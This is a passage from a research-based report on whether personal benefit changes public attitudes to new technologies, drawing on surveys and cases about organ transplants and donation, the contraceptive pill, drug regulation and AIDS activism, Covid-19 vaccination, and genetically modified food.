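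In May 1968, before those rules existed, surgeons in Richmond, Virginia, removed the heart of Bruce Tucker, a Black labourer with a severe head injury, without his family's consent. His brother sued, and in 1972 a jury found for the surgeons.

The use of heart transplants seems to have fallen because too few patients survived, and risen again once survival improved. Public opinion had little to do with either change. Critical press coverage may have made some hospitals more cautious, but the timing follows survival rates much more closely than any known change in public attitudes.

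### Japan after the Wada case

Juro Wada performed Japan's first heart transplant in Sapporo on 8 August 1968. The donor was a 21-year-old student who had nearly drowned, and the recipient, who was 18, lived for 83 days. Critics then questioned whether the student had really been dead and whether the recipient had needed a new heart. A group of them filed a criminal complaint that December. Prosecutors investigated Wada for homicide and dropped the case in 1970 for lack of evidence.

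Surgeons in Japan did not transplant another heart until February 1999. Parliament had passed an Organ Transplant Act in 1997, but it let doctors treat a brain-dead patient as a donor only if the patient had agreed in writing and the family did not object, and it barred children under 15 from donating. Japan had just 86 brain-dead donors in the nearly 13 years before looser rules took effect.

Japanese opinion shifted mostly before anyone could benefit. In surveys from the early 1980s, about three in ten people accepted brain death as death. By the mid-1990s roughly half did, although surgeons were not yet transplanting hearts from brain-dead donors. In a later national survey, *Public appraisal of government efforts and participation intent in medico-ethical policymaking*, 70 percent said they had formed their opinion around the time of the Act or of the first transplant from a brain-dead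 donor. Years of argument over the law seem more likely than personal benefit to have caused the shift.

Patients helped to change Japan's transplant law. As with IVF in Italy, a small group with a great deal at stake pressed for the change. Families of children with failing hearts had to raise large sums for operations abroad, and in 2008 an international declaration by transplant doctors urged countries to meet their own need for organs. In 2009 Japan's parliament amended the law to let families consent to donation when a patient had left no instructions, and to allow children to donate.

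Donation in Japan rose but is still very low, with about 150 deceased donors in 2023 and around 16,000 people waiting for an organ. The United States had 8,416 donors after brain death in 2025 and 8,129 after circulatory death, in which doctors declare death because the heart has stopped (HealthDay, 2026). The table shows donation rates alongside survey answers from HRSA and from a 2021 survey by Japan's Cabinet Office.

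| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Deceased donors per million people | 48 (2025) | about 1.2 (2023) |
| Have signed up as a donor (US) or recorded a decision either way (Japan) | 53% | 10% |
| Would follow a relative's known wish to donate | 85% | 91% |
| Would donate a relative's organs if the wish were unknown | 69% | 39% |

The Japanese are at least as ready as Americans to carry out a relative's known wish. The Japanese and Americans differ when the wish is unknown, as it usually is in Japan because so few people there record one.

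Attitudes cannot explain all of the fortyfold difference. American law requires hospitals to report deaths and imminent deaths to the organisations that recover organs. Japanese hospitals have no such duty, and many lack the staff to manage a donation. The Japanese also have not turned against transplants as such. About nine in ten kidney transplants in Japan use a kidney from a living donor, usually a relative, so nobody has to decide whether the donor is dead.

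### Recipients gain and donors' families decide

Tyrone Dumas of Milwaukee received a kidney in February 2025 after nearly three years of trying. He wrote to thank the donor's family but never heard back, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *Here's who suffers most when thousands opt out of organ donor lists* (2026). Dumas benefited from the transplant, while the family had to consider donation around the time of a death. If the donor was brain-dead, they did so while a machine kept the donor's chest rising and falling.

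An American is about four times as likely to join the waiting list for an organ as to become a deceased donor. According to the same article, someone joins the list every eight minutes, or about 65,700 people a year. There are some 16,500 deceased donors a year. The chance of needing an organ gives people a reason to want others to donate, but a much weaker reason to sign up themselves, because patients can receive an organ whether or not they ever registered to give one.

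In *Attitudes of young adults from the UK towards organ donation and transplantation*, a small survey of 119 people, 78 percent were favourable to receiving an organ and 64 percent to donating one.

People's doubts about death also involve more than a fear that doctors will act too soon. *A scoping review of the perceptions of death* describes a 2015 survey that asked 1,096 Americans about a patient in an irreversible coma and told them that removing the organs would cause the death. Of those surveyed, 71 percent thought it should be legal for such patients to donate. The patient was hypothetical and the prognosis was certain, and real families can rarely be so sure. Still, many people seem willing to accept donation before death if the patient has chosen it. They may object far more to doctors being wrong about a patient's condition, or to not being told the truth.

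### Approving of donation and signing up

Many more people support organ donation than commit to donating their own organs. HRSA found that 93 percent of Americans support donation, but 53 percent have signed up as donors. In England, about 80 percent support it in principle, while 56 percent say they would donate some or all of their organs and another 25 percent say they would consider it.

Some of the American gap is inertia. According to HRSA, 46 percent of adults had not signed up as donors, but 47 percent of those wanted their organs donated anyway, and 66 percent of that group said they would be willing to register. Out of every 1,000 adults, about 216 wanted to donate but had not signed up, and about 143 of them said they would be willing to. Researchers who study intentions call such people "inclined abstainers".

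When HRSA asked unregistered people who wanted to donate why they had not signed up, 30 percent mentioned their health, 21 percent wanted more information, and 16 percent worried that doctors would not treat them properly in an emergency.

Registration has also grown without a comparable change in attitudes. American City & County's *U.S. Public Is Taking Action to Support Organ Donation* reports that the share of Americans who had given permission on a driving licence or donor card rose from 28 percent in 1993 to 53 percent in 2005. Support was already above 90 percent at the start, so there was little opposition to reduce. Convenience probably matters more, since nearly nine in ten registered donors signed up at a motor vehicle office.

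YouGov found that a third of Americans know someone who has received an organ. When it asked registered donors why they had signed up, some said they had known someone who needed a transplant. These answers are the best evidence here that benefit to someone close changes behaviour, but they are people's own explanations, and nothing suggests that these donors had been opposed before.

Support for changing the law is much weaker than support for donation. In the HRSA survey, 53 percent of Americans said they would support presumed consent, under which everyone is a donor unless they opt out, and 37 percent said they would opt out themselves. In May 2020 England adopted a version in which doctors still consult the family, and support for donation in principle barely changed.

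### The BBC's *Panorama* in 1980

On 13 October 1980 the BBC's current affairs programme *Panorama* broadcast "Transplants: Are the Donors Really Dead?" It featured American patients who had recovered after doctors reportedly gave them up as brain-dead. British doctors protested that none of these patients would have been diagnosed as brain-dead under the British tests, which check whether the brainstem has permanently stopped working.

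The supply of donor kidneys fell after the broadcast, and transplant doctors later said it took more than a year to recover. British surgeons had been transplanting kidneys for about twenty years by then, and many families knew what a transplant could do, yet a single television programme still disrupted donation. It is unclear how much of the fall came from families refusing and how much from hospital doctors who no longer wanted to raise the subject.

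### American withdrawals in 2024 and 2025

Something similar happened in the United States in the autumn of 2024, after a congressional hearing publicized the case of a Kentucky man who, in 2021, reportedly woke while being taken to surgery to have his organs removed. AP's *People opt out of organ donation programs* reports that about 170 people a day then left the national donor register, ten times as many as in the same week a year earlier. In France, where the law presumes consent, the same allegation led the number of people registering a refusal to rise from about 100 a day to 1,000.

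HRSA conducted its survey from September 2024 to February 2025, so it overlapped with this scare. Support for donation was nevertheless three points higher than in 2019.

A second, larger wave followed in July 2025. On 20 July the *New York Times* reported on rushed or premature attempts to recover organs, and the next day the federal health department, HHS, published its own findings. HHS had examined 351 cases in which donation was authorised but did not go ahead, all handled by the organisation serving Kentucky and parts of two neighbouring states. It found concerning features in 103 of them, and in at least 28 the patient may not have been dead when procurement began. Abandoned cases are not a fair sample of all donations, but the findings gave people a real reason for concern.

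Removals from the national register rose from an average of 52 a day to 412. The Center for Health Journalism reports that Texas had more than 4,200 removals in a week and Arizona had its highest monthly total ever. The trade association for organ procurement organisations blamed the newspaper. In a letter quoted in *Withdrawals from deceased donor registries* (2025), it called the increase the "largest spike in registry removals ever recorded" in the country.

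Far fewer people left donor registers than stayed or joined. KFF Health News' *Lost in Transmission* reports that over 31,000 Texans asked to leave the register in 2025, while more than 570,000 signed up. No complete national count exists, and some state records are hard to interpret. Florida logged more removals in 2023, before either scare, than in 2025.

A fall in new registrations may matter more than the withdrawals. In Kentucky, where the scandal began, Donate Life Kentucky (2026) counted 87,238 newly registered donors in 2024 and 75,242 in 2025, a drop of 14 percent. In January and February 2026 it added about 3,400 a month, down from an average of about 6,300 in 2025. Its figures depend partly on when licensing offices send in their records.

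The number of deceased kidney donors also fell, from 15,937 in 2024 to 15,274 in 2025, according to Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026). AOPO (2026), the same trade association, called it the first annual decline in deceased donation in 14 years and linked it to the "tens of thousands" of people who had left registers.

The withdrawals can explain almost none of that decline. If 50,000 people left, roughly 500 of them would die within a year, since about 1 percent of American adults die annually. AP reports that only about 1 percent of deaths permit organ donation, so the withdrawals would mean about five fewer donors, while the actual fall was 663. More families may have refused, or hospitals and procurement organisations may have become more careful about whom they treated as a donor. The decline also began in June, before the July articles, though a Senate investigation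 published that month had already criticised the system.

Patients in the United States received just over 49,000 organ transplants in 2025, up from 48,150 in 2024, although the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Public mistrust linked to drop in deceased donor organ donations* (2026) reports that kidney transplants fell by 116.

General attitudes also seem to have stayed favorable. ASTS, a professional society of American transplant surgeons, surveyed adults in August 2025, weeks after the reports, and found broad support for donation and deep trust in transplant professionals. The society has an interest in that result, but the result fits the earlier pattern, in which approval stays high while some people withdraw as donors.

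The distrust has already led to new restrictions. Kentucky passed a law requiring a pause in donation planning whenever anyone raises a concern about the patient, and similar national rules are in preparation. In August 2026, the government moved to close the Kentucky organisation, which denies wrongdoing and plans to appeal, according to ABC News' *US moves to shut a Kentucky organ donation group, citing safety failures* (2026).

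Stein (2026) also reports in *Are you an organ donor?* that transplant teams may now discuss donation with a family before the family has decided whether to continue life support, which the rules used to forbid. In *A new policy could help solve the U.S. organ shortage*, Stein (2026) describes new guidelines for recovering organs by keeping blood flowing through them after death has been declared. The guidelines are meant to protect donors, but bioethicists still have serious doubts about the procedure.

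## New drugs: the contraceptive pill, AIDS medicines and Covid-19 vaccines

Unlike organ donors, most people who take a medicine expect to benefit from it. If personal benefit reduces opposition, drugs are a likely place to see it happen. In the United States, the Catholic Church opposed the contraceptive pill, a safety law hindered the first AIDS medicines, and part of the public resisted the Covid-19 vaccines.

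### Majorities supported birth control before the pill existed

Bailey traces contraception from the law of 1873 to modern approval of the pill. Most Americans already supported birth control when pollsters began asking about it in the 1930s. In 1937 Gallup found 73 percent in favour of government clinics providing birth control to married people who wanted it, according to Catholics for Choice's *A Half Century of Defiance*. Taylor's *Public Opinion Regarding Various Forms of Sexual Behavior* (1978) gives 69 percent for a similar question in 1940 and 64 percent in 1947. A 1943 *Fortune* poll found nearly 85 percent of women in favour of access for all married women.

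The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the pill as a contraceptive in 1960. In a Gallup poll published that February, a few months before the approval, 72 percent said that birth control information should be available to anyone who wanted it, and 14 percent said it should not, according to The Palimpsest's *Gallups galore*. Over half a million women were already taking the pill by then. The FDA had approved it for menstrual complaints in 1957, and The Saturday Evening Post's *The 150-Year Battle Over Birth Control* (2023) says that many women promptly began reporting severe menstrual complaints to their doctors.

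None of these polls included a question about a hormone pill, and some people who approved of diaphragms and condoms may have disliked the pill. But the polls give no evidence that most people opposed it at first.

Support grew afterwards. In December 1959, 72 percent of people told Gallup that birth control information should be available to anyone who wanted it. About 90 percent agreed when another survey organisation repeated the question in the 1970s. Taylor sorted the answers by year of birth, which gives a rough check on whether personal benefit explains the rise. Between 1959 and 1974, approval rose by 12 points, from 81 to 93 percent, among people born between 1925 and 1939, who were young enough to use the pill. It rose by 15 points, from 73 to 88 percent, among those born between 1908 and 1924. The women in this older group were between 36 and 52 in 1959, so most had few or no fertile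 years left. Some were no doubt glad of the pill for their daughters' sake. But if using the pill had been the main reason for the change, approval should have risen more in the younger group. Generational change added to the rise, because about 95 percent of adults born after 1940 approved.

The law changed more slowly than public opinion. For decades, legislators in some states kept restrictions on contraceptives that most Americans, as far as the polls show, did not want. Connecticut could prosecute married couples for using contraceptives until 1965, when the Supreme Court struck down its law. The Court extended the same protection to unmarried people in 1972.

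### Catholics and the encyclical of 1968

The Catholic Church forbade every method of birth control except the rhythm method, which means abstaining from sex on fertile days. The demographers Charles Westoff and Larry Bumpass tracked the share of American Catholic women who used other methods. Whitehead's essay *Consequences of the Contraceptive Mentality*, which defends the church's teaching, quotes what appear to be their figures: 30 percent in 1955, 51 percent in 1965 and 68 percent in 1970. Among women under 25, the figure was 78 percent.

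In July 1968, between the last two surveys, Pope Paul VI issued *Humanae Vitae*, an encyclical (a formal letter on doctrine) that upheld the ban and applied it to the pill. Use of forbidden methods had risen by about 2 percentage points a year in the decade to 1965, and it rose by more than 3 points a year over the next five years. Without a survey from 1968, nobody can tell whether the encyclical slowed the trend for a while, but it clearly did not reverse it.

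The opposition to contraception came from the Catholic hierarchy, and lay opinion moved at least as fast as lay behaviour, so Catholic use of contraception is a weaker example of behaviour overtaking stated opposition than it looks. In 1965, when about half of Catholic women were using forbidden methods, a Harris poll found that 52 percent of Catholics thought the church should allow birth control devices. By March 1967, seven in ten wanted the church to change its position, while only one in three used the pill or a mechanical contraceptive, according to N.Z.P.A.-Reuter's *U.S. Laity Would Welcome Changes*, so many evidently wanted the rule changed without using those methods themselves. Almost a third of Catholic women were already ignoring the rule in 1955, when there was no pill.

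Many early users may not have thought they were defying the church. Fink (2017), in *How the Pill affected Catholic married women in the 1960s*, recalls that many women expected the church to approve the pill because it left the sexual act unchanged. Gallup found in 1965 that 61 percent of Catholics who knew of the church's opposition to birth control expected the church to approve it eventually. A papal commission then recommended letting couples decide, and its report leaked. Priests in confession often told couples to follow their own judgement. When the encyclical came, many women kept taking the pill.

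Priests are a useful comparison because they had no use for the pill themselves. One survey that Whitehead cites found that 40 percent of American priests agreed with the church's position before the encyclical and 29 percent afterwards. In April 1971, however, Gallup found that 52 percent of priests agreed with the ban and 41 percent disagreed. The true level of support is therefore uncertain, but both surveys suggest that a large minority of priests rejected the ban for reasons unrelated to personal benefit, perhaps including what they heard from parishioners.

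Catholic doctrine on contraception has not changed, but the church cannot stop couples from buying the pill at a pharmacy. *Trends in Contraceptive Use Among Catholics in the United States* (Fehring and Schlidt, 2001) reports that in 1995 only about 3 percent of Catholic women of childbearing age were using natural methods, and that sterilisation had become the most common form of contraception among them. In February 2025, 84 percent of American Catholics told Pew Research Center (2025) that the church should allow birth control.

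Women who took the pill also wanted more regulation of it. Early versions contained far more hormone than modern ones and caused blood clots in some users. Feminist activists interrupted Senate hearings in 1970 to ask why no women who had taken the pill were testifying and why doctors had not warned users of the risks. Later that year the FDA ordered manufacturers to put a printed warning for patients in every packet, which was then very unusual for a prescription drug. Those women valued contraception and wanted a safer product, so their use of the pill was poor evidence that they were satisfied with how it was regulated.

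### The drug law that followed thalidomide

Until 1962 an American company had to give the FDA evidence only that a new drug was safe. If the agency did not object within a set period, usually 60 days, the company could start selling the drug. In 1957 a West German firm introduced a sedative called thalidomide. Doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women, and about 10,000 children were born with missing or malformed limbs and other injuries. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly asked the American applicant for better safety data and refused to approve the drug, which kept it off the American market.

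Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris Amendments in October 1962 with no votes against. Since then, the FDA has had to approve each new drug before anyone can sell it, and companies have had to prove that it works with "substantial evidence" from well-controlled trials. They usually run trials in three phases. Phase 1 tests safety in a small group, phase 2 looks for signs of benefit, and phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in more patients. The process often takes years.

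A unanimous vote is only indirect evidence of what the public thinks. More directly, a 2016 poll by the news site STAT and Harvard found that nearly six in ten Americans opposed weakening the standards to get drugs approved faster. Most of them had probably taken medicines that had gone through the approval system.

### What people with AIDS demanded

The law's protection could be useless to someone diagnosed with AIDS in the mid-1980s, because many patients died within a year or two, well before a trial could finish. The first effective drug, AZT, reached the market in March 1987. Researchers had stopped its main trial early because nineteen patients on the placebo had died, compared with one on AZT.

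ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, formed in New York that month. On 11 October 1988 more than 1,000 protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, and police arrested about 180 of them. The activists had studied the regulations closely and brought detailed demands. They wanted patients to have access to drugs that had passed phase 1, and researchers to stop using placebos where a treatment existed. They also asked for trials to admit women, people of colour and drug users, and for patients to sit on the committees that designed the research.

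The government made three main exceptions to the 1962 system between 1987 and 1992:

- **Expanded access** (1987) lets seriously ill people outside a trial receive a drug that is still under study, if the manufacturer agrees and the FDA permits it.
- **Parallel track**, which officials backed in 1989 and made formal in 1992, was a version for people with HIV who could not join a trial. More than 20,000 people received the drug ddI before its approval under an early form of the scheme.
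- **Accelerated approval** (1992) lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease on an early sign that it probably works, such as a rise in the white blood cells that HIV destroys. The company must then run a further trial to confirm that patients really do better, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if they do not.

Patients deserve much of the credit, but they had powerful allies. The Reagan administration already wanted lighter regulation of business, and the expanded access rule took effect only two months after ACT UP formed. Public affection for people with AIDS had little to do with it, as 51 percent of Americans favoured quarantining them in a *Los Angeles Times* poll in December 1985. As with IVF in Italy and transplants in Japan, the pressure came from the few people with the most at stake.

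### The general rule survived

The exceptions left in place the 1962 law's central requirement that companies show a drug works. Of the 55 new drugs that the FDA's main drug centre approved in 2023, nine went through accelerated approval. The FDA has also loosened its ordinary standard, and accepts a single large trial, with supporting evidence, more often than it once did.

Some of the patients' representatives came to defend this requirement. In 1993 a large European trial called Concorde found that giving AZT before symptoms appeared did not help people with HIV live longer. Activists who had fought for speed began to worry that they were taking toxic drugs without knowing whether the drugs worked. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had split from ACT UP, asked the FDA not to rush a new drug called saquinavir to market before a bigger trial. Other AIDS activists were furious. The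 FDA approved saquinavir in December 1995. Combinations that included drugs of its type soon cut American AIDS deaths, by almost half in 1997 alone.

Patients also lost some fights in which they had a very strong personal stake. The FDA gave the cancer drug Avastin accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008, but later trials failed to show that it helped women live longer. Women who believed that Avastin was keeping them alive pleaded with the agency at a hearing in 2011, but it withdrew the approval for breast cancer that November.

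The Right to Try Act of 2018 went further than the exceptions made during the AIDS years by removing the FDA from the decision. A patient with a life-threatening illness who has run out of approved treatments and cannot join a trial can ask a company directly for a drug that has passed phase 1. About 40 states had already passed similar laws. But the FDA's annual summaries show that companies supply only a few drugs a year under the federal act. The agency receives more than 1,000 requests a year for expanded access and allows over 99 percent of them.

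So the FDA had rarely been the obstacle. The act does not require companies to provide a drug, and they may refuse for reasons such as scarce supplies or the fear that a death outside a trial will damage the drug's prospects. Evidently, access to untested drugs appealed to legislators, but the act did little to change what patients could get. In 2025 Montana tried to get round this problem with a law that licenses clinics to offer treatments that have passed only phase 1 trials.

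### The same people before and after Covid-19 vaccination

The evidence on Covid-19 vaccines is better than the polls on IVF and the pill, which compared different samples of people years apart. In mid-January 2021, when few adults could get vaccinated, the American health policy research organisation KFF asked a national sample of 1,009 adults when they would do so (KFF, 2021). In June, about two months after every adult had become eligible, it interviewed 878 (87 percent) of the same people again.

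| Answer in January 2021 | People re-interviewed | Vaccinated by June | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "As soon as possible" | 395 | 92% | ±6 points |
| "Wait and see" | 242 | 54% | ±8 points |
| "Only if required" or "definitely not" | 168 | 24% | ±10 points |

People with a definite intention mostly did what they had said they would. A forecast in January that the first group would get vaccinated and the third would not would have been correct for 87 percent of them. Intentions predicted behaviour better here than in most research on the subject, probably because the question named one specific act a few months away. For the "wait and see" group, a forecast would have been little better than chance, roughly as their answer implied.

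KFF reports that 21 percent of all adults had been hesitant or opposed in January and had since been vaccinated. The published shares give a rough estimate of how many of them had been firmly opposed. Sixteen percent of adults were firm opponents who remained unvaccinated. They made up 76 percent of January's firm opponents, who were therefore about 21 percent of adults (16 ÷ 0.76). This means about 5 percent of adults had been firmly opposed and were later vaccinated. The rest of the newly vaccinated group, about 16 percent of adults and three quarters of that group, had been waiting to see.

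Opposition to the vaccine therefore seems to fade more if pollsters count everyone who did not want it straight away, rather than only those who firmly refused it. By the broader definition, about half of American adults were opposed in January, and roughly 40 percent of them had changed course by June. By the narrower one, about a fifth were opposed, and a quarter of those had changed course.

Monthly polls, each with a new sample, show the same difference. The share of adults who wanted to "wait and see" before getting a Covid-19 vaccine fell from 39 percent in December 2020 to 31 percent in January and 22 percent in February, according to KFF slides. In February, about one in five adults still said they would refuse the vaccine or get it only if required. Undecided people also accounted for the change in Australian views on donating spare IVF embryos.

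About 6 percent of all adults in the panel had planned in January to get vaccinated quickly or to wait and see, but by June said they would refuse or get vaccinated only if required. Within the margins of error, this group was as large as the group of firm opponents who had been vaccinated. Many of those who turned against vaccination cited side effects, sometimes ones they had seen in a husband or friend, so watching other people use a technology can also put someone off it.

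The panel is limited because vaccination was self-reported, the subgroups were small, and June 2021 was early enough that some of the people who were waiting then would have had the vaccine by Christmas.

### Why people who had hesitated got vaccinated

People deciding whether to take a first dose have not yet benefited from it. Those who changed their minds had to rely on what they expected, what they saw happen to others and what other people wanted of them. KFF asked them to explain in their own words why they changed their minds.

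About a quarter mentioned seeing others come through it safely. This fits the "proof" explanation, as does IVF after Louise Brown's birth, because the evidence came from what had happened to other people. About one in ten mentioned a conversation with a doctor or other health worker.

Seventeen percent of the converts said a relative had persuaded them, and 8 percent described pressure from family or friends. One Indiana woman who had said "definitely not" in January explained that her husband "bugged me to get it and I gave in". Her answer doesn't suggest that she had come to like the vaccine.

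People who had waited to get vaccinated expected less benefit than those who had been eager from the start. Twenty-one percent of them gave protecting themselves as their main reason, compared with 33 percent of the eager group. After vaccination, 14 percent of those who had waited said they felt relieved, compared with 29 percent of the eager group. Nineteen percent felt neutral or no different, compared with 5 percent. These answers show at most a small tendency to warm to a technology after benefiting from it.

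Jobs and travel were among the most common reasons why some firm opponents had been vaccinated. Those reasons became much more important in the following months. When the meat company Tyson Foods announced a vaccine requirement in August 2021, fewer than half of its roughly 120,000 American workers were vaccinated. By late October, more than 96 percent were. In Canada, Alexander Karaivanov and colleagues estimated that first doses rose by more than 60 percent when a province announced that people would need proof of vaccination for restaurants and similar places. There was a similar rush in France in July 2021, after President Macron announced that people would need a health pass for cafés and trains.

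Not everyone who threatened to quit over a vaccine mandate did so. In an October 2021 survey, about 9 percent of American adults were unvaccinated workers who said they would quit rather than accept a mandate with no testing option. Only about 1 percent of adults said they had left a job over a vaccine requirement. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap between threats and action, because many of the 9 percent had not yet faced a mandate, but it does show that a poll can exaggerate what people will give up for an objection.

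The mandates changed people's behavior much more than their opinions. Jeremy Ward and colleagues found that the French pass raised vaccination, but many of the people vaccinated kept their doubts. Someone who inferred preferences from uptake alone would conclude that all of these people wanted the vaccine.

### Vaccine uptake and attitudes up to 2026

By May 2023 about 81 percent of Americans had received at least one dose of a Covid-19 vaccine, but only between a fifth and a quarter of adults took an updated vaccine in each season from 2022–23 to 2024–25. If use led to lasting acceptance, most of those who had been vaccinated should have kept taking the updated vaccines. Pharmacies gave fewer Covid-19 shots in autumn 2025 than a year earlier, and the share of adults vaccinated in the 2025–26 season was probably below a fifth.

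Falling uptake is weak evidence of growing opposition. Most people had some immunity by then from vaccination or infection, so another dose offered a healthy adult less than the first had. The vaccines also became harder to get. In August 2025 the FDA limited its approval of the updated vaccines to people aged 65 and over and younger people with a condition that raised their risk. That autumn the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped recommending the vaccine routinely and told people to decide in consultation with a health professional.

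Attitudes did get worse, however. In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, the share of Americans who thought getting the vaccine was safer than getting Covid-19 fell from 75 percent in April 2021 to 63 percent in autumn 2023. Tens of millions of people were vaccinated between those two surveys, most without serious harm. By early 2026, only about half of Americans trusted the CDC for reliable information about vaccines.

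Some of the distrust has spread to older vaccines. The share of American children starting kindergarten with an exemption from at least one required vaccine rose from 2.5 percent in the 2019–20 school year to 3.6 percent in 2024–25. Nearly all of their parents would have been vaccinated as children. The vaccines had made measles and polio so rare that few of those parents had ever seen a case, which makes the benefit easy to overlook.

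## Genetically modified food and genetically engineered medicine

Genetic modification means changing an organism's DNA directly, usually by inserting a gene from another species. In 1978 scientists working with the American company Genentech gave bacteria genes for human insulin, and the bacteria produced the hormone. American regulators approved this insulin in 1982. Plant scientists used the same basic technique to make maize that kills insect pests and soya that survives a weedkiller. American farmers began growing these crops on a large scale in 1996, and European shoppers and governments soon resisted them.

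### Why patients accepted engineered insulin

People with type 1 diabetes die without insulin. Before genetically engineered insulin became available in 1982, they injected insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle, so the engineered version replaced a drug they already relied on. In the late 1980s some patients in Britain and Switzerland complained that the new insulin gave them less warning when their blood sugar fell dangerously low. Trials mostly failed to confirm this, and the patients were objecting to the drug's effects rather than to the use of engineered bacteria to make it.

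Patients did not have a free choice for long, because manufacturers gradually stopped selling animal insulin in most rich countries. Some people who did not need the drug also resisted it. In the 1980s the German firm Hoechst planned to make insulin with engineered bacteria near Frankfurt, but local opponents and the courts helped delay production until 1998. Meanwhile, German patients injected engineered insulin from abroad.

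### What Europeans told Eurobarometer

Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion survey, began asking about biotechnology in 1991. In *Agricultural Biotech And Public Attitudes In The EU*, the social psychologist George Gaskell compares public views of seven uses of biotechnology. The survey asked about putting human genes into bacteria to make medicines, such as "insulin for diabetics", and about using biotechnology in food, for example to add protein, make it keep longer or change its taste. People said whether they thought each use was beneficial, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. Medicines ranked near the top of the seven and food ranked last.

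The wording of the questions explains part of the gap, because a life-saving drug sounds better than a tastier tomato. But the wording of the food question was also favorable, since it listed advantages that no modified crop then on the market offered shoppers.

Opposition to genetically modified food grew in the late 1990s. In a 1999 survey, 43 percent of Europeans called modified food useful and 38 percent called it acceptable, according to a press report republished by IATP, an American farm policy institute. Support for medical uses of genetic engineering also fell, but remained high. *Biotechnology and the European public*, by Allum, Bauer and colleagues, also describes widespread opposition to modified food and positive attitudes to medical uses.

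Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues (2006), in *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005*, found that among people who had a view on all four questions, 58 percent opposed modified food and 42 percent supported it. The European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010) reports that support had drifted down since 1996 and that opponents outnumbered supporters by three to one, so most of the public was opposed unless more than a third had no opinion. Modified food therefore faced a hostile majority, unlike IVF, transplants or the pill.

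Concern may have eased since, but the available survey figures are not comparable. In 2010, 66 percent of Europeans told another Eurobarometer survey that they worried about modified organisms in food. In 2019, only 27 percent chose modified ingredients from a list of food concerns, but they could pick only a few items. Wording may also have made Europe look unusually hostile. HortiDaily's *EU consumers less negative about GMOs than previously believed* reports that an analysis of 241 studies found that researchers had asked Europeans slightly different questions from those they asked elsewhere.

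### Bidding real money for biscuits

Surveys of shoppers suffer from hypothetical bias, so *Do consumers really refuse to buy genetically modified food?* (2004), by the economists Charles Noussair, Stéphane Robin and Bernard Ruffieux, reports an experiment in which people bid for food with real money. The researchers recruited 97 people in Grenoble, chosen to resemble the French population. Participants tasted several products and bid for each, then bid again as the researchers told them more about what was in it.

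The researchers used a form of Vickrey auction, in which everyone makes a secret bid and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. This gives people a reason to bid what the product is worth to them. Suppose a packet of biscuits is worth €2 to someone who bids €1.50. Bidding low doesn't reduce the price they pay if they win, but it loses them the biscuits if someone else bids between €1.50 and €2.

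| Response on learning that the product contained modified ingredients | Share of buyers |
|---|---|
| Refused to buy it | 35% |
| Bid less, by 26.5% on average | 42% |
| Bid the same or more | 23% |

In the last group, 18 percent of buyers bid the same and 5 percent bid more, according to Collins in the *New Zealand Herald*.

Ruffieux's summary, *Consumer behaviours when confronted with GMOs in food* (2005), contrasts these results with survey answers. When the researchers asked people whether they would buy modified chips or tomatoes, 91.7 percent said they would reject them, but far fewer refused them in the auction. Bailey and Andreessen describe this mismatch, which was much more common here than in the research on health behaviour.

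But the auction confirmed that most people disliked modified food. In the team's surveys, 89 percent of French people opposed having it in their diet and 79 percent wanted a ban. In the auction, 77 percent either refused the modified product or would buy it only at a lower price. The surveys greatly overstated how many people would refuse to buy it, but were much closer on how many objected to it.

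Those who refused tended to have bid little for the ordinary version, so they gave up less by refusing. At the end, the researchers provided general information about genetic modification, which made almost no difference to the bids.

The experiment had only 97 participants, so the share of the population that would refuse could be about 10 points higher or lower than the 35 percent observed. Participants also made their choices only once, in a laboratory, and about cheap snacks. Most importantly, the modified products offered them no advantage, so the experiment shows how many people would tolerate modified food but not whether a benefit would persuade those who refused it.

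### Fruit stalls in six countries

John Knight and colleagues at the University of Otago tested whether shoppers would choose genetically modified fruit if it offered a benefit. At roadside stalls in New Zealand, Sweden, Germany, France, Belgium and Britain, they sold cherries, strawberries or grapes labelled as organic, as local with low pesticide residues, or as "100% spray-free, genetically modified". All the fruit was actually the same, unmodified and low in residues. Prices were at the market rate or 15 percent above or below it, and the combination of prices changed after every 50 customers. Students told customers about the experiment after they had chosen their fruit but before they paid.

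*GM Food With Consumer Benefits Proves Popular Choice* (Knight, Scitizen, 2007) reports on purchases by 2,736 customers. When all the fruit cost the same, organic sold best in every country. When organic fruit cost 15 percent more than the market price and genetically modified fruit cost 15 percent less, the modified fruit took the largest share in New Zealand, Sweden and Germany, and at least 30 percent in Britain and France. At those prices, organic fruit cost about 35 percent more than modified fruit (1.15 ÷ 0.85). These shares are estimates from a statistical model of the purchases.

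The researchers also put the same choices to people on paper in New Zealand, Sweden and Germany. At those prices, New Zealanders and Swedes said they would mostly choose organic fruit, and Germans the low-residue kind, according to The Fish Site's *Consumers More Likely to Choose GM if Benefits Clear*. The researchers think people gave the answers they felt others expected.

The stalls provide better evidence than the auction that a benefit matters, but they cannot show how much. The benefit and the modification appeared on the same label, and no stall sold unmodified spray-free fruit. Some buyers may have wanted unsprayed fruit enough to accept the modification, while others may have picked the cheapest fruit. The stalls were also in only one location per country, and people who stop at roadside stalls may not be typical shoppers.

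Other research has found that many people still reject modified food when they know its benefits. Genetic Literacy Project's *How to change consumer perception of crop biotechnology and GMO foods* (2018), an article written by researchers and published on a site that favours the technology, reports that 35 to 50 percent of participants, depending on the product, refused modified food at any price even after learning how it could benefit them. Beghin (2020) describes a study in which 162 French and 166 American consumers made hypothetical choices about apples that do not brown when cut. The French participants placed no value on this advantage, and both groups valued the apples less if they were produced by genetic modification or gene editing.

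### Real modified bread in Switzerland

In 2008 a Swiss team sold three kinds of corn bread, one made with maize that really was genetically modified, at market stalls in five places. The team ran the study, reported in *How would Swiss consumers decide if they had freedom of choice?* (Aerni, Scholderer and Ermen, 2011), because Swiss retailers assumed that shoppers would avoid such food. The sellers pointed out all three kinds to each customer, so nobody bought the modified loaf by mistake.

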